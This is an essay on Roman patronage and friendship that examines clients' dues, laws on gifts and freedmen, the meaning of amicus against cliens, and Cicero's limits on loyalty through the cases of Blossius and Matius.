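Whether anyone collected the dole every day is quite uncertain. Lampe says that clients received it each day they came to the house. But Martial's figure of a hundred quadrantes is for a single payment, and he does not always connect it with the morning call. In a poem that Parker quotes (4.68), the money goes with an invitation to dinner, at which the host eats well and Martial looks on. In another (10.70), Martial goes to the baths to collect it late in the afternoon, tired out. In Juvenal's first satire, a consul works out at the end of the year how much the dole has added to his income. This suggests regular payments, but the joke depends on the fact that a consul should not be queuing for the dole.

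The cost to the patron is another reason for doubt. If 100 clients came every day and each received 6.25 sesterces, the patron would spend about 228,000 sesterces a year. A senator had to own property worth at least a million. At a return of six per cent, that would bring in 60,000 a year, not enough to pay even thirty daily callers. Very rich men could have paid more, but most patrons must have had few paid callers, or paid them only on some days. It seems safer to treat the 25 asses as the going rate for a day's attendance than as a daily wage.

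### The patron's curse

The Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest written law code, protected clients. A commission drew up the code around 450 BC, but the original tablets are lost, so editors such as Crawford (1996), in *Twelve Tables*, reassemble it from quotations in much later authors. The clause on patrons, numbered 8.21 in many editions, reads, "If a patron has defrauded his client, let him be *sacer*."

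A man who was *sacer* was forfeit to a god, and anyone could kill him without committing murder. The clause that made a patron *sacer* for cheating a client survives because the late Roman scholar Servius quoted it to explain a line of Virgil (*Aeneid* 6.609), in which people who have cheated a client are punished in the underworld alongside people who have struck a parent. Romans evidently regarded cheating a client as a terrible wrong.

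It is harder to see how the clause could have helped a cheated client. It gave him no compensation, and the surviving text does not specify what counted as fraud or who decided. He would also have needed somebody willing to kill a powerful man with a large household. There seems to be no record of a patron being killed under it.

Dionysius of Halicarnassus gives by far the fullest account of what patrons and clients owed each other (2.9–11). He says Romulus established these duties and let each plebeian choose any patrician as his patron. The patron had to explain the law to his clients, look after their money and contracts as a father would for his sons, sue people who wronged them, and defend them when they were sued. The clients had to help with dowries for the patron's daughters if he was short of money, ransom him or his children from an enemy, and pay his fines and his losses in private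 lawsuits. They also shared the costs of his public offices, and all these contributions counted as thanks rather than loans.

According to Dionysius, neither patron nor client could accuse the other in court, testify or vote against him, or side with his enemies. Anyone who did so was guilty of treason, and any man could kill him as an offering to the Jupiter of the underworld. The Twelve Tables set the same penalty, but the surviving clause mentions only the patron.

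There are good reasons to distrust Dionysius. He came to Rome in 30 BC and finished his history in 7 BC, as Balsdon (2012) notes in *Dionysius on Romulus*, so he was writing about events some seven centuries earlier. In his subtitle, Balsdon raises the possibility that the chapters on Romulus were a political pamphlet. Joubert (2000), in *Dionysius of Halicarnassus and the origin of patronage*, considers the whole picture anachronistic and connects it with the idealisation of patronage under Augustus. Dionysius also wanted to show that the Romans were really Greeks and behaved better than other Greeks. He contrasts Romulus's kindly arrangement with that of the Thessalians, who beat their dependants like slaves.

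He even claims that, thanks to Romulus, the Romans settled their political quarrels without killing each other for 630 years, until the time of Gaius Gracchus. His translator notes that this ignores the killing of Gaius's brother Tiberius in 133 BC.

His clients are also oddly prosperous. They could help with a nobleman's dowries and fines, while the people in *For Murena* had nothing to offer but their company. He may have been thinking of rich dependants, or imagining a time when patrons were poorer.

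One of his rules, the ban on patrons and clients suing or testifying against each other, has better support. Lampe cites an inscribed Roman law for it, and the antiquarian Gellius for the principle that a man could testify for a client even against a blood relation. The ban on voting against each other is less believable after 139 BC, when Rome introduced the secret ballot, because nobody could check it.

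### Paying with something other than money

Dionysius says that patrons accepted no gifts of money from their clients, which is strange given his list of things clients had to pay for. Lampe's explanation is that clients contributed to a patron's extraordinary expenses, while Romans frowned on other gifts of money. But patrons did take presents, and Romans passed laws to stop the practice.

The Cincian law, probably of 204 BC, allowed clients to give their patrons only very small presents. It also banned advocates from taking money or gifts for pleading a case (Tacitus, *Annals* 11.5). In Livy, the elder Cato says Romans needed the law because the common people had begun to pay tribute to the Senate (34.4.9). A Publician law of about the same time dealt with presents at the Saturnalia, a December festival. According to the late Roman writer Macrobius, greedy patrons had been using the festival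 to extract gifts from clients who could not afford them, so a tribune called Publicius allowed people to send only wax candles to anyone richer than themselves.

These laws favoured the weaker party, at least on paper, but the Cincian law was not very effective. Roman jurists later classed it as an "imperfect" law because it forbade excessive gifts but did not cancel those already given. In AD 47, when senators wanted it enforced against advocates who took large fees, the emperor Claudius instead allowed fees of up to 10,000 sesterces (*Annals* 11.7). A client living on the dole would have needed to save 1,600 payments to cover the maximum fee.

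The ban on fees protected the client's money, but it also left the patron with a claim on the client's time that had no fixed limit. If the client could have paid his advocate, he would have owed him nothing after the trial. Because the speech was free, he remained in debt for it, and nobody could tell him when he had done enough in return. Quintus urged his brother to call in this kind of debt.

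### What freedmen owed

The law was much stricter with freedmen. A freed slave owed his former owner lifelong respect (*obsequium*) and usually some unpaid work. On his release he promised a set number of *operae*, which the jurist Paul defines as days' duties (*Digest* 38.1.1, in the sixth-century collection of Roman legal writing). If he failed to perform them, the patron could sue, but the freedman needed a magistrate's permission to summon his patron to court. The jurist Gaius gives a penalty of 10,000 sesterces for doing so without it (*Institutes* 4.46).

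A slave was in no position to bargain over his freedom, so jurists and legislators limited what a patron could demand. The work could not be disgraceful or endanger the freedman's life, and a patron who had freed a prostitute could not require her to continue that work for him (*Digest* 38.1.38). A freedman normally fed and clothed himself while he worked, but if he could not, the patron had to feed him (38.1.18). Freed people who were Roman citizens and had two children of their own no longer owed any days of work. As with other clients, no court could force patron and freedman to testify against each other.

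Many patrons and freedmen also did business together, often to the benefit of both. Lampe describes the Faenii, who traded in perfumes through freedmen in Rome, Capua, Puteoli, Ischia and Lyon. Senators who thought trade beneath them could profit from it through such agents, and some of the agents became very rich. A patron took less risk in trusting a shop in Gaul to a freedman he had trained for years and could take to court than in trusting it to a stranger.

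Patrons found respect harder to enforce than work. In AD 56 the Senate debated whether patrons should be able to re-enslave freedmen who had treated them badly (*Annals* 13.26–27). Some speakers complained that an injured patron could only banish the offender a hundred miles from Rome, to the pleasant coast of Campania. Others objected that a few men's faults should not reduce the rights of all freedmen, who were by then a large part of the population. Nero told the Senate to judge complaints individually and leave freedmen's general rights unchanged.

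### Where the law stopped

The law did not require a freeborn client to visit his patron in the morning, or the patron to plead for him in court, lend him money or invite him to dinner. Lampe describes the tie as merely moral, social and economic, and says either party could end it at any time. Apart from the legal limits on fraud, gifts and testimony, each had to rely on the other's concern for his reputation.

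The threat of a bad reputation usually worked better for the patron than for the client. Quintus tells Marcus to make the men he has saved understand that if they fail him now, nobody will ever think well of them again (21). An advocate with friends in every part of the city could make such a threat believable. A client could damage a patron's name too, and Quintus took household gossip seriously. But a patron had many clients, so one client's grievance mattered much less to him than his displeasure did to the client.

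Often not even concern for his reputation held a man to a promise of future help. Quintus recommends the method of Gaius Cotta, an expert campaigner, though he admits that a follower of Plato will find it hard to accept. Cotta promised his help to everybody unless some duty prevented it, then gave it where he thought it would benefit him most (47). Quintus reasons that many who asked would never need the help, and that others would forgive a man who seemed to have been prevented from giving it. A refusal made an enemy at once, while a broken promise might make one later or not at all (48). A follower could easily spend months walking behind a candidate because of a promise the candidate had never expected to keep.

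The client's best protection was that he could leave. Quintus knew that callers went from one candidate's house to another's, and advised his brother to win them over with attention. Moving between patrons suited people who wanted little from any one of them, and some did rather well from it, but it was harder for a man waiting for his patron to defend him in court. Seneca complained that clients had once looked for a powerful friend but now wanted loot, and that if a lonely old man changed his will, his morning caller would go to someone else's door (*Letters* 19.4, in the sourcebook chapter *Patronage*).

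## Was "friend" only a polite word for "client"?

The evidence is against reading *amicus* ("friend") as only a polite word for "client", though historians have argued since the 1930s about what it meant when used between unequals. If it was only a polite word, Cicero's advice to friends of unequal rank has little to do with the people who queued for the dole. Romans did use "friend" to spare a dependant's pride. A man who walked behind a candidate for weeks could call himself the candidate's friend without being corrected. But this courtesy worked only because the word normally implied affection. Slaves and freedmen also used it of each other, when there was no difference in rank to hide.

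### Friendship as party politics

Ronald Syme, in *The Roman Revolution* (1939), treated *amicitia* as a political weapon, not a feeling. Ten years later Lily Ross Taylor called it the "good old word" for party politics (quoted by Rollinger). Rome had no organised parties, so historians who wanted to explain how men won consulships needed something else that held politicians together. The *Handbook on Electioneering* seems to support this view, since it defines a candidate's friends broadly. But Quintus meant that definition only for campaigns, so he evidently knew a narrower one.

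Peter Brunt replied in an essay of 1965 that *amicitia* also covered real affection, and that it did not settle which side a man took in politics. Cicero's speeches support this view. When he defended Murena in 63 BC, he was opposing his friend Sulpicius and had to explain himself at some length. Nine years later another friend, Laterensis, lost an election for aedile, a junior magistracy, to Gnaeus Plancius and prosecuted him. Cicero defended Plancius. Ganter (2017), in *Patronus und amicus*, notes that Cicero often had to justify appearing against one friend for the sake of another. The friendships could survive such trials. Seventeen years after Murena's trial, Sulpicius was protecting Cicero's friends in Greece.

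Most historians now accept Brunt's view of the politics. The cases of Sulpicius and Laterensis show that friends could oppose each other, but both men came from noble families, so their cases don't show what a senator meant when he called a much humbler man his friend.

### A courtesy that left rank plain

Saller thinks that Romans called some of their inferiors friends out of politeness. In a passage that Konstan quotes, he says that they extended "the courtesy of the label *amicus*" without letting it obscure who stood higher. He also finds the English word "friendship" misleading for the relationship between a senior aristocrat and an ambitious junior, because it sounds egalitarian. Latin speakers could easily indicate the difference in rank, and spoke of "great friends" and "powerful friends" above them and of "lesser" or "humble" friends below.

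In *On Duties* (2.69–70), while discussing whom to help, Cicero explains why someone might need the courtesy of being called a friend. Rich and successful men dislike being under an obligation, and suspect that anyone who does them a favour expects something back. In the translation excerpted in *Panaetius of Rhodes*, having accepted a patron or being called clients is "bitter as death" to them. A poor man, by contrast, is grateful to those who have helped him and to those who might, and he plays down anything he does in return.

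So being called a client hurt people who had a position to lose, which explains why a senator would avoid the word when writing to a town councillor or a younger senator. It does not prove that the men he called friends were really clients, because a proud man might also resent the word if it was untrue. Someone whose rank was beyond doubt could even joke about being a client. In 45 BC Publius Vatinius, a former consul whom Cicero had once defended in court, asked for Cicero's support again and called himself a client (*Letters to his Friends* 5.9). Rollinger sensibly warns against taking this literally.

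Being called a friend did not guarantee equal treatment at dinner. Pliny describes a dinner (2.6) at which the host served the best dishes to himself and a few others and gave everyone else scraps. He also served three grades of wine in little flasks: the best for himself and Pliny's group, the next for his lesser friends, and the worst for the freedmen. Pliny, a senator, says he was no particular friend of the host, yet he was served better wine than people the host called friends. The host was therefore grading his guests by rank rather than by how well he knew them.

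Pliny told his neighbour at the table that he gave all his own guests the same wine, even the freedmen. This was not expensive, he explained, because he drank their cheaper wine instead of serving them his usual one. He ends the letter by offering the story to his young friend Avitus as a warning against combining luxury with meanness. Pliny disapproved of serving guests different wines according to rank, but he assumed that a senator would have friends of lower rank at his table.

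Juvenal's fifth satire describes a much nastier dinner. The rich Virro has ignored Trebius for two months and invites him only to fill an empty place. Virro drinks old wine and eats fine fish, while Trebius gets wine too bad for cleaning wool and bread too hard to bite. Juvenal calls food the profit of a great "friendship" (14), and two lines later he calls Trebius a neglected "client". If Trebius came into 400,000 sesterces, Juvenal says, Virro would call him brother and offer him the best cuts (132–137).

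Juvenal exaggerates, but for the satire to work, readers had to recognise the behaviour and think that Virro was wronging Trebius. If *amicus* had meant only "client", Virro would have owed Trebius no more than a dinner of some kind, and readers would have had little to be indignant about.

Seneca, who had known crowded reception halls as Nero's minister, states the objection directly. In *On Benefits* (6.34), he calls sorting friends into classes an old trick of kings and their imitators. He says Gaius Gracchus and then Livius Drusus started the practice at Rome, receiving some followers alone, some in small groups and the rest in a crowd. In his view, these politicians had chief friends and ordinary friends, but "never true friends". He asks how a man can show loyalty or speak frankly if he has to wait his turn to say good morning.

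Seneca confirms that great men counted their callers as friends. He thinks they were wrong to, but he does not say that a humble man could never be a true friend. Miriam Griffin, whose 2003 article is the subject of First Things' *Seneca and Roman Society*, points out that Seneca generally describes relations between equals and assumes that a favour creates the bond. On that view, a caller might become a great man's friend through the favours they did each other, but not simply by calling on him.

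### Poets and their rich friends

Poets wrote more than anyone else about their richer friends. Horace, a freedman's son, describes in *Satires* 1.6 how he joined the circle of Maecenas after the poets Virgil and Varius recommended him. When he met Maecenas, Horace was so shy that he could only gulp out a few words, and he did not pretend to have a distinguished father. Maecenas answered briefly. Nine months later he called Horace back and, in the translation that Konstan uses, "bade me be numbered amongst your friends".

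This sounds more like joining a club than making a friend, and some scholars have suggested that Maecenas put Horace's name on an actual list of welcome visitors. Horace was still proud of being accepted, because Maecenas had chosen him for his character and not his birth. Cicero's Laelius would have approved of that reason. But the decision was Maecenas's alone, and Horace had to wait nine months to hear it.

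White (1978), in *Amicitia and the Profession of Poetry in Early Imperial Rome*, argues that historians create difficulties for themselves by calling the relationships between poets and their rich friends patronage. The word is not classical, since the Latin *patronagium* appears once, in 1448. In White's view, the poets and their friends followed the ordinary Roman code of friendship. They gave each other presents, sometimes exchanged dinners, and took turns reciting poems and applauding. Many of the poets were equestrians, who ranked far above the poorest citizens.

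White adds that great men did have *clientes*, the "almost faceless numbers" at the edge of their acquaintance, and called the people they knew better *amici*. This suggests that the choice of word depended on a man's familiarity with the household as well as his rank.

Saller was answering this argument when he warned against assuming a single code for all *amici*, and a poem by Martial (9.2), most of which White quotes, supports him. Martial attacks a man named Lupus for spending everything on his mistress. She drinks fine wine cooled with snow, while his guest eats black bread. Eight Syrians carry her litter, but his friend's body will go to the grave on a pauper's bier. Within a dozen lines Martial calls the neglected man a guest, a companion, a client and a friend. The code that White describes certainly existed, and Lupus was breaking it, but a poor friend could do little about that.

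In a three-line poem (2.55), Martial tells Sextus that he wanted to love him, but Sextus prefers to be courted. Martial will obey, but if he courts Sextus he will not love him. The verb for courting is *colere*, which Romans also used for tilling a field and worshipping a god. Ancient scholars, rightly or wrongly, derived *cliens* from it, so a Roman reader could probably hear "client" in the poem without Martial using the word.

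Elsewhere Martial says a man who comes for dinner loves the boar and the oysters, not the host (9.14). He complains to Fabianus (3.36) that after thirty years he still has to perform the duties of a new friend, such as waiting outside the house at dawn. He seems to have thought long acquaintance should excuse him. Martial was playing a part, as Parker warns, but his jokes depend on a difference between attendance and affection that his readers understood. They also show that a patron could spoil the affection by insisting on attendance.

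### Can historians detect affection?

Konstan maintains that *amicitia* always kept its central meaning of a voluntary bond of affection, even when people of different rank used it. If so, nobody can be certain whether a humble man who calls a senator his friend means it or is using a formula. The modern English word "friend" is ambiguous in the same way. Konstan points out elsewhere that British barristers call their opponents "my learned friend", and nobody concludes that friendship is a legal relationship.

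One of his examples is Pliny's letter to Trajan about Nymphidius Lupus (10.87), a former chief centurion who had served with Pliny when both were officers. Pliny says he began to feel a warm affection for Lupus then, and that it grew simply because the friendship lasted so long. This is believable, since many friendships grow that way. But Pliny was asking the emperor to help Lupus's son, so he had a reason to make the tie sound close.

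Historians face this difficulty with most Roman letters, because good manners required warmth. In the spring of 49 BC, at the start of the civil war, Mark Antony wrote to Cicero to keep him from joining Pompey. He said that he loved Cicero far more than Cicero supposed, and that only Caesar was dearer to him. They disliked each other, and six years later Antony had Cicero killed. Rollinger uses the letter to show that politicians used the language of loving friendship even with men they could not stand. He thinks this language came from the philosophers' ideal of friendship and helped people overlook differences of wealth and importance that might have hindered an exchange of favours.

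Rollinger rejects the idea that "friend" was a euphemism for "client", saying that Cicero and his contemporaries never used the two words as synonyms. They stressed equality and hinted at rank when they spoke of friendship, but made the difference in power explicit when they spoke of clients. He admits that historians still cannot always tell which relationship they are looking at and sometimes have to rely on intuition.

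Ganter goes further and doubts that friends and clients were separate categories. Inequality does not distinguish them, because a senator could act as patron to another senator in court, and the junior man in a relationship might outrank the senior one twenty years later. Affection does not distinguish them either, since politicians made friends for advantage and patrons could be fond of their clients. Speakers instead chose the word that suited their purpose, using *amicus* to suggest that any difference in rank should not matter and *cliens* to draw attention to it.

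Her main example is Cicero's defence of Plancius. Plancius had sheltered Cicero during his exile in 58 BC, and Cicero was now returning the favour. In the speech Cicero hardly ever calls Plancius his friend, although he uses the word freely of Laterensis, the prosecutor. Yet at the end he wept and embraced Plancius in court. Laterensis had tried to spoil the effect in advance by mocking the "little tear" Cicero had shed at an earlier trial, but the jury acquitted Plancius.

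Ganter argues that a patron might come to feel real grief for his client because everyone expected him to weep, though she does not claim to know what Cicero felt. Her argument seems plausible, and it weakens the assumption behind much of the dispute, that conventional expressions of affection must be insincere.

Her account of the two words also fits the satirists better than Rollinger's rule does. Juvenal and Martial apply both words to the same man, but with some care. Juvenal writes of friendship when describing what Trebius hoped for, and of a client when describing how Virro treated him. Konstan is still right that the contrast would have little effect if *amicus* had not implied affection.

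### Friends on tombstones

All these writers were educated men, and most were well off, but inscriptions record many other people. Scholars have counted 475 inscriptions from Rome and the surrounding area that contain *amicus* or its feminine, *amica*. Soldiers stationed in the city account for 151. Maria Letizia Caldelli studied another 315, all from tombs, and found that the great majority involve people of low status, including slaves and freedmen, and that their friends were mostly their equals.

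That leaves only nine or ten honorary inscriptions, which people usually set up for a superior. Silvio Panciera collected them and concluded that the "friend" in them was a patron, and that the relationship had not begun in mutual affection. Konstan replied that if "friend" had been a standard politeness between patrons and clients, it should appear much more often in the huge number of inscriptions that honour senators and equestrians.

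This is a fair objection, but it does not prove that the few who did write *amicus* felt any affection. A dependant who wanted to please a great man had good reason to write *patronus*, an honourable title. By writing *amicus* he also claimed something for himself, and the small number may show only that few people dared to do so.

The word was less rare in some other places. At Brescia, in northern Italy, seven of the 23 inscriptions about friendship are honorary, and these seven make up about a tenth of all the honorary inscriptions in the district. One of them praises an officer, Gaius Bellicius Primus, for the outstanding good faith of his friendship. The word "patron" comes at the end of the inscription, in smaller letters.

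The epitaphs are more useful as evidence against the idea of a euphemism. Williams gives them as much attention as literature and finds that the two differ. In Latin literature a man's *amica* is usually his mistress, but in prose epitaphs men and women, slave and free, commemorate each other as *amici* and *amicae* with no hint of a sexual relationship. In *Craig A. Williams*, a review of Williams's book, Konstan (2013) accepts that slaves and masters also called each other friends, and that historians should not read the word in these inscriptions as a cover for patronage.

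Williams illustrates a monument from Novara, in northern Italy, that a freedwoman named Appia Faventina dedicated to herself, her husband, six of her own freedmen and freedwomen, and two friends. She was the legal patron of the six and listed them separately from the friends. In Rome, unnamed friends paid for a plaque to a slave called Optata. They were presumably slaves or freed people themselves, so they had no difference in rank to disguise with the word "friend".

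Epitaphs have their own conventions, and people seldom carve complaints on a tomb. One exception is at Pompeii, where the freedman Vesonius Phileros built a tomb for himself, his former owner and a friend, and a second inscription on it curses a friend who betrayed him. Epitaphs also provide little evidence about friendship between people of very different rank, because so many of the friends were equals. But more than two-thirds of the soldiers' inscriptions show that the friend was also an heir, which suggests a good deal of trust. Williams also argues that Romans who called an unequal tie *amicitia* were not covering up clientage, because they thought friends could properly be useful to each other as long as usefulness was not the main motive.

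### Fictive friendship

Crook (2011), in *Fictive-friendship and the Fourth Gospel*, proposes the term "fictive friendship" for doubtful cases between friendship and patronage, in which people use the language of friendship to mask dependence and make it less shameful. On this account, friends have equal status and exchange things of equal value, while a patron and client are unequal in both respects. Crook models the term on "fictive kinship", as when unrelated people call each other brother. He does not mean it as an insult, or deny that such people might be fond of each other. The test is whether both can speak frankly, which the Greeks called *parrhesia*.

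The argument is that friendship cannot exist without frank speech, and that inequality removes it. Crook writes in the article's summary that unequal status and unequal exchange "naturally and necessarily" put an end to frank speech, but later allows that it can appear between unequals. Only the second version is defensible. Konstan retells a story from Cicero about the Calabrian poet Ennius and the nobleman Scipio Nasica. When Nasica called on Ennius, a maid told him, untruthfully, that her master was out. When Ennius returned the visit, Nasica shouted from inside that he was not at home. Ennius said that he recognised the voice, and Nasica called him insolent, because Nasica had believed Ennius's maid but Ennius would not believe Nasica himself. Whether or not this happened, Cicero thought that a poet and a nobleman could talk to each other like this.

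Equality did not guarantee frankness either. After Caesar's murder, Antony, then consul, and Cicero, a former consul, exchanged letters professing an affection that neither felt. Their friendship was fictive, although neither was the other's client.

Crook's main Roman evidence is a letter in which Horace warns young Lollius how careful he must be around a powerful friend (*Epistles* 1.18). Horace calls both parties only *amicus*, so the vocabulary cannot show whether Lollius would be a friend or a client. Crook supposes that Horace was writing from experience, and says that the real question about Horace and Maecenas is whether they could speak frankly with each other.

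Another of Horace's letters, *Epistles* 1.7, helps to answer this question. Horace had promised Maecenas that he would be in the country for five days, but he stayed away all August. He now tells Maecenas that he will not be back until spring, and that if Maecenas wants him always at hand, he will have to give Horace back his youth and his black hair. Horace is grateful for Maecenas's gifts, but he will return them all if they mean that he must come when called (34).

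Horace then tells a story about Philippus, a busy advocate, who takes up an auctioneer called Volteius Mena for his own amusement and persuades him to buy a farm. The farm ruins Mena. He rides to Philippus's house in the middle of the night, calls him "patron" and begs to have his old life back. Horace also calls Mena a client, whereas he addresses Maecenas as "dear friend". White knows of no other clear passage that uses "patron" and "client" together outside a few special contexts, such as that of freedmen and their former owners.

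By Crook's test, Horace's friendship with Maecenas was more than fictive, at least on this occasion. Horace refused a very powerful man something he wanted and published the refusal, though he was tactful and said he would come in the spring "if you allow it" (13). One letter about a long holiday does not show that he could have criticised Maecenas's politics, and he could write it only because Maecenas was willing to tolerate it. The warning to Lollius fits Crook's description much better, since Lollius was about to attach himself to someone whose temper he did not yet know.

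## How far did loyalty to a powerful friend have to go?

Cicero thought that loyalty to a friend should stop short of wrongdoing, especially against the state, though he allowed some leeway when a friend's life or reputation was in danger. Not everyone agreed. Julius Caesar's friend Gaius Matius stood by him through a civil war that Matius thought wrong, and mourned him openly after his murder. Under the emperors, a man might have to defend himself in the Senate just for having been friends with a powerful man who fell from favor.

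### Blossius and the Capitol

In 133 BC Tiberius Gracchus, a nobleman and tribune, passed a law to share out public land among poor citizens. A crowd of senators killed him later that year. In 132 the consuls, Laenas and Rupilius, investigated his supporters, with Laelius as one of their advisers. Blossius of Cumae, a Stoic philosopher, asked Laelius for mercy.

In section 37 of *On Friendship*, Laelius says Blossius pleaded that he thought so highly of Gracchus that he felt bound to do whatever Gracchus wanted. Laelius asked whether that included setting fire to the Capitol, the hill where Rome's greatest temple stood. Blossius said Gracchus would never have wanted that, "but if he had I should have obeyed" (translation from Perseus). Laelius calls this impious and adds that Blossius led Gracchus's madness more than he followed it, then fled to Asia Minor in fear of the inquiry. There Blossius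 joined Aristonicus, who was fighting the Romans, and killed himself after Aristonicus lost.

In Plutarch's version (*Life of Tiberius Gracchus, 20*, Lexundria), the questioner is Scipio Nasica, who had led the senators against Gracchus. When several people pressed Blossius, he said it would have been right to obey, because Gracchus would not have given such an order unless it was in the people's interest. The court acquitted him, and he went to Asia only afterwards.

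It is hard to know which answer Blossius gave, because Plutarch was writing more than two centuries after the event and Cicero had a lesson to teach. In Cicero's version, Blossius would obey because Gracchus was his friend, and in Plutarch's, because he trusted Gracchus's judgement. The second answer is more sensible, since people often have good reason to trust a friend who knows more than they do. But Blossius took this trust too far. If he was certain that Gracchus would order only what was good for the people, he would have thought any order good for them, even one to burn a temple.

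Blossius was also much the weaker of the two. According to a note in the translation, Cumae did not yet have Roman citizenship, so he was an outsider at Rome who relied on noble hosts.

### Why friendship excuses no wrong

Laelius argues from his belief that friendship begins when people see virtue in each other. If Gracchus loved Blossius because he thought him a good man, Blossius would destroy the reason for that love by doing wrong for Gracchus, so he could hardly use the friendship as an excuse.

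Laelius concedes that perfectly wise friends could safely grant each other everything, because neither would ever want anything wrong (38). But he is talking about friends as they really are, who need a rule. He takes his examples from the best men in Roman history, such as Fabricius Luscinus and Aemilius Papus, who were twice consuls together. Nobody could suspect either of them of asking the other to break an oath or harm the state, and both would have thought it as wrong to ask as to agree. So he lays down the law that friends should neither ask for dishonourable things nor do them if asked (40).

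In section 44 of Cicero's *De Amicitia*, Laelius says friends should do honourable things for each other without waiting to be asked, and give honest advice, sternly if necessary. By this standard, Blossius failed Gracchus as well as Rome, because he should have tried to talk Gracchus out of his plans.

Laelius's argument from virtue does not quite prove his point, because two friends who make the same moral mistake can go on admiring each other. If Gracchus had sincerely believed that burning the Capitol was right, he would have thought Blossius a better man for helping, and their friendship would have survived. Laelius also needs the simpler claim that a wrong done for a friend is still a wrong. That claim is hard to deny, and it does not depend on any theory about how friendships begin.

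For a dependant, the ban on making immoral requests is the more useful half of the rule, because a powerful man has more people to ask and can punish those who refuse. In Shuckburgh's translation of Cicero (chapter 10), Laelius reports Scipio's remark that people who make such requests accuse anyone who refuses of breaking the laws of friendship, and that the quarrel often leads to lasting hatred. A senator could survive having another senator as an enemy, but although Cicero gives the client a good reason to refuse his patron, he does not say who would protect the client afterwards.

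### Whose republic?

Cicero opposed the Gracchi, and so does his Laelius. In sections 41 to 43, Laelius says that Tiberius tried to make himself king, and did reign for a few months. He dreads what Tiberius's brother Gaius will do as tribune. He says that good men who fall into friendships with such people by accident are free to leave them, but that wicked men should face a penalty, no lighter for followers than for leaders. Falconer notes that in political language "good men" meant the aristocratic party. Laelius's advice could therefore mean that respectable people should desert reformers.

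Laelius also complains about the secret ballot, which Rome had extended to juries in 137 BC, and predicts that the mob will decide the most important business. He wants people to be free to leave a friend like Gracchus, but he regrets a reform that lets humbler people vote in secret against the wishes of friends such as himself.

Laelius's sympathies are just as plain when he says he cannot speak without tears of what Gracchus's followers did to Publius Scipio. According to Falconer's note, this Scipio was probably Nasica, who had to leave Rome after leading the attack on Gracchus and died soon afterwards. The senators who followed Nasica had killed a tribune without a trial, but Laelius does not ask whether they had done wrong for the sake of a friend. Publius Rupilius, one of the consuls who ran the inquiry into Gracchus's supporters, had won his office with the help of Laelius's friend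 Scipio Aemilianus.

Laelius also says that Themistocles and Coriolanus, two exiled generals, killed themselves because nobody would help them against their own countries. Both suicides are doubtful. Falconer notes that Thucydides wrote that Themistocles died a natural death, and that an early Roman historian wrote that Coriolanus lived to a great age.

Konstan asks in *Loyalty* whose Republic Cicero was defending. When two sides are fighting for control of the state, who has the right to call the other disloyal? As consul in 63 BC, Cicero denounced the senator Catiline and spoke as though he represented the whole Republic. Catiline came from a far older family than Cicero's and, according to the historian Sallust, replied that a man of his ancestry had no reason to overthrow the Republic.

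This does not make the rule wrong. Most people would agree that nobody should help a friend attack their country, and an admirer of Gracchus could have used the same rule against Nasica's friends. But the rule is least helpful in a civil conflict, where both sides say they are saving the country and followers have to decide which to believe.

### The exception in section 61

Laelius later relaxes his rule. In the translation of section 61 on Perseus, he says that if a friend's wishes are "not altogether honourable" but involve the friend's life or reputation, we should turn aside from the straight path to help him, so long as utter disgrace does not follow. Falconer notes that this seems to conflict with section 40.

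Taken strictly, sections 40 and 61 of Cicero's De amicitia contradict each other. The first forbids anything dishonourable, while the second forbids only the worst disgrace, so a good friend may apparently do something slightly disgraceful. But Laelius makes this exception for saving a friend from ruin, not for helping with his ambitions. He may have been thinking of acts like those he mentions in section 57, such as pleading with an unworthy man on a friend's behalf.

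Greeks had discussed the problem before Cicero. In *Noctes Atticae* (1927, translated by John Rolfe), Gellius tells of Chilo, an early Greek sage who had to serve as one of three judges when a friend faced a capital charge. Chilo voted to condemn him but persuaded the other two to acquit, and he was still uneasy about it on his deathbed. Gellius also quotes Theophrastus, the Greek philosopher whose book Cicero is supposed to have imitated. As translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *On Enduring Shame for the Sake of Friends*, Theophrastus says that a man should accept a small disgrace if it brings his friend a great advantage, because the good he does makes up for the damage to his name.

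Gellius complained that Theophrastus gave no clear examples. According to Konstan, Gellius also found Cicero's advice too vague to use, except in a case as extreme as taking up arms against one's country. That criticism is fair, but Cicero's exception could not have excused Blossius, because burning the Capitol would have been an utter disgrace by almost any Roman's standards.

It is harder to say what a friend standing beside Gracchus should have done when Nasica's men arrived. Gracchus's life was certainly in danger. Laelius would have called it disgraceful to defend him, while Gracchus's supporters would have said the same of running away. Laelius adds that a man should not neglect his reputation, since the goodwill of his fellow citizens is a useful weapon. This suggests that what counted as utter disgrace depended partly on what other people thought. The exception therefore makes Cicero's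 rule less absolute in private matters, though he clearly did not mean it to excuse harm to the state.

### Matius mourns Caesar

Cicero soon had to deal with a friend, Matius, who had put friendship first. According to the introduction to UMKC's *Letter XCI*, Matius had followed Caesar out of friendship and admiration, not, like many others, in the hope of gain. After Caesar's murder, Matius grieved openly and helped run public games in Caesar's honour. In August 44 BC, Trebatius, a mutual friend of Cicero and Matius, told Cicero that Matius was hurt by reports that Cicero was criticising him.

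Cicero's reply, in *Cicero's Letters to his Friends, Book 11* (11.27), begins with a long account of what Matius had done for him. Matius had encouraged Caesar to like him and, after Pompey's defeat, had hurried from Tarentum to Brundisium to comfort him. Cicero then says that if Caesar was a tyrant, "as I think he was", people can take two views of Matius's conduct. His own is that Matius deserves praise for showing affection to a friend even after his death. Others say that the freedom of one's country should come before a friend's life.

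This other view is much closer to what Cicero had Laelius say about Gracchus. Cicero was probably being tactful, and he also owed Matius a good deal. The commentary in UMKC's *Letter XCII* calls Cicero's letter a work of art but treats this as its defect, and prefers the plain sincerity of Matius's reply.

Matius answers (11.28) that his critics put country before friendship as if they had already proved that Caesar's death was good for the country. He says he has not reached that height of philosophy. He writes that in the political quarrel "it was not Caesar that I followed, but a friend", whom he refused to desert although he disapproved of what was happening. He had tried to prevent the war and wanted the losers spared. When Caesar won, Matius took neither office nor money, and even lost some of his property under one of Caesar's laws. Many of those now celebrating the murder had kept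 their positions thanks to that law.

Matius then defends his right to grieve. He says that even slaves have always been free to fear, rejoice and grieve, and that the champions of liberty now want to take this freedom away by force. He describes the games as a private duty to a dead friend, and says he could not refuse when Caesar's young heir, the future Augustus, asked him. People also objected to his visits to Antony, then consul. Matius replies that the same people visit Antony in crowds to ask for favours, and that Caesar never told him whom he could have as a friend.

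Matius is convincing about grief. Laelius's rule forbids friends to ask for or do shameful things, and mourning is not shameful. Laelius himself mourns Scipio throughout the dialogue. Matius was also unlike Blossius, because he gave his powerful friend the honest advice that Laelius asks for. Cicero says that nobody had spoken more strongly against starting the war or for moderation after it, and that he had never met anyone who disputed this. Matius stayed with Caesar when Caesar ignored his advice, and several people, including Cicero, were better off because he did.

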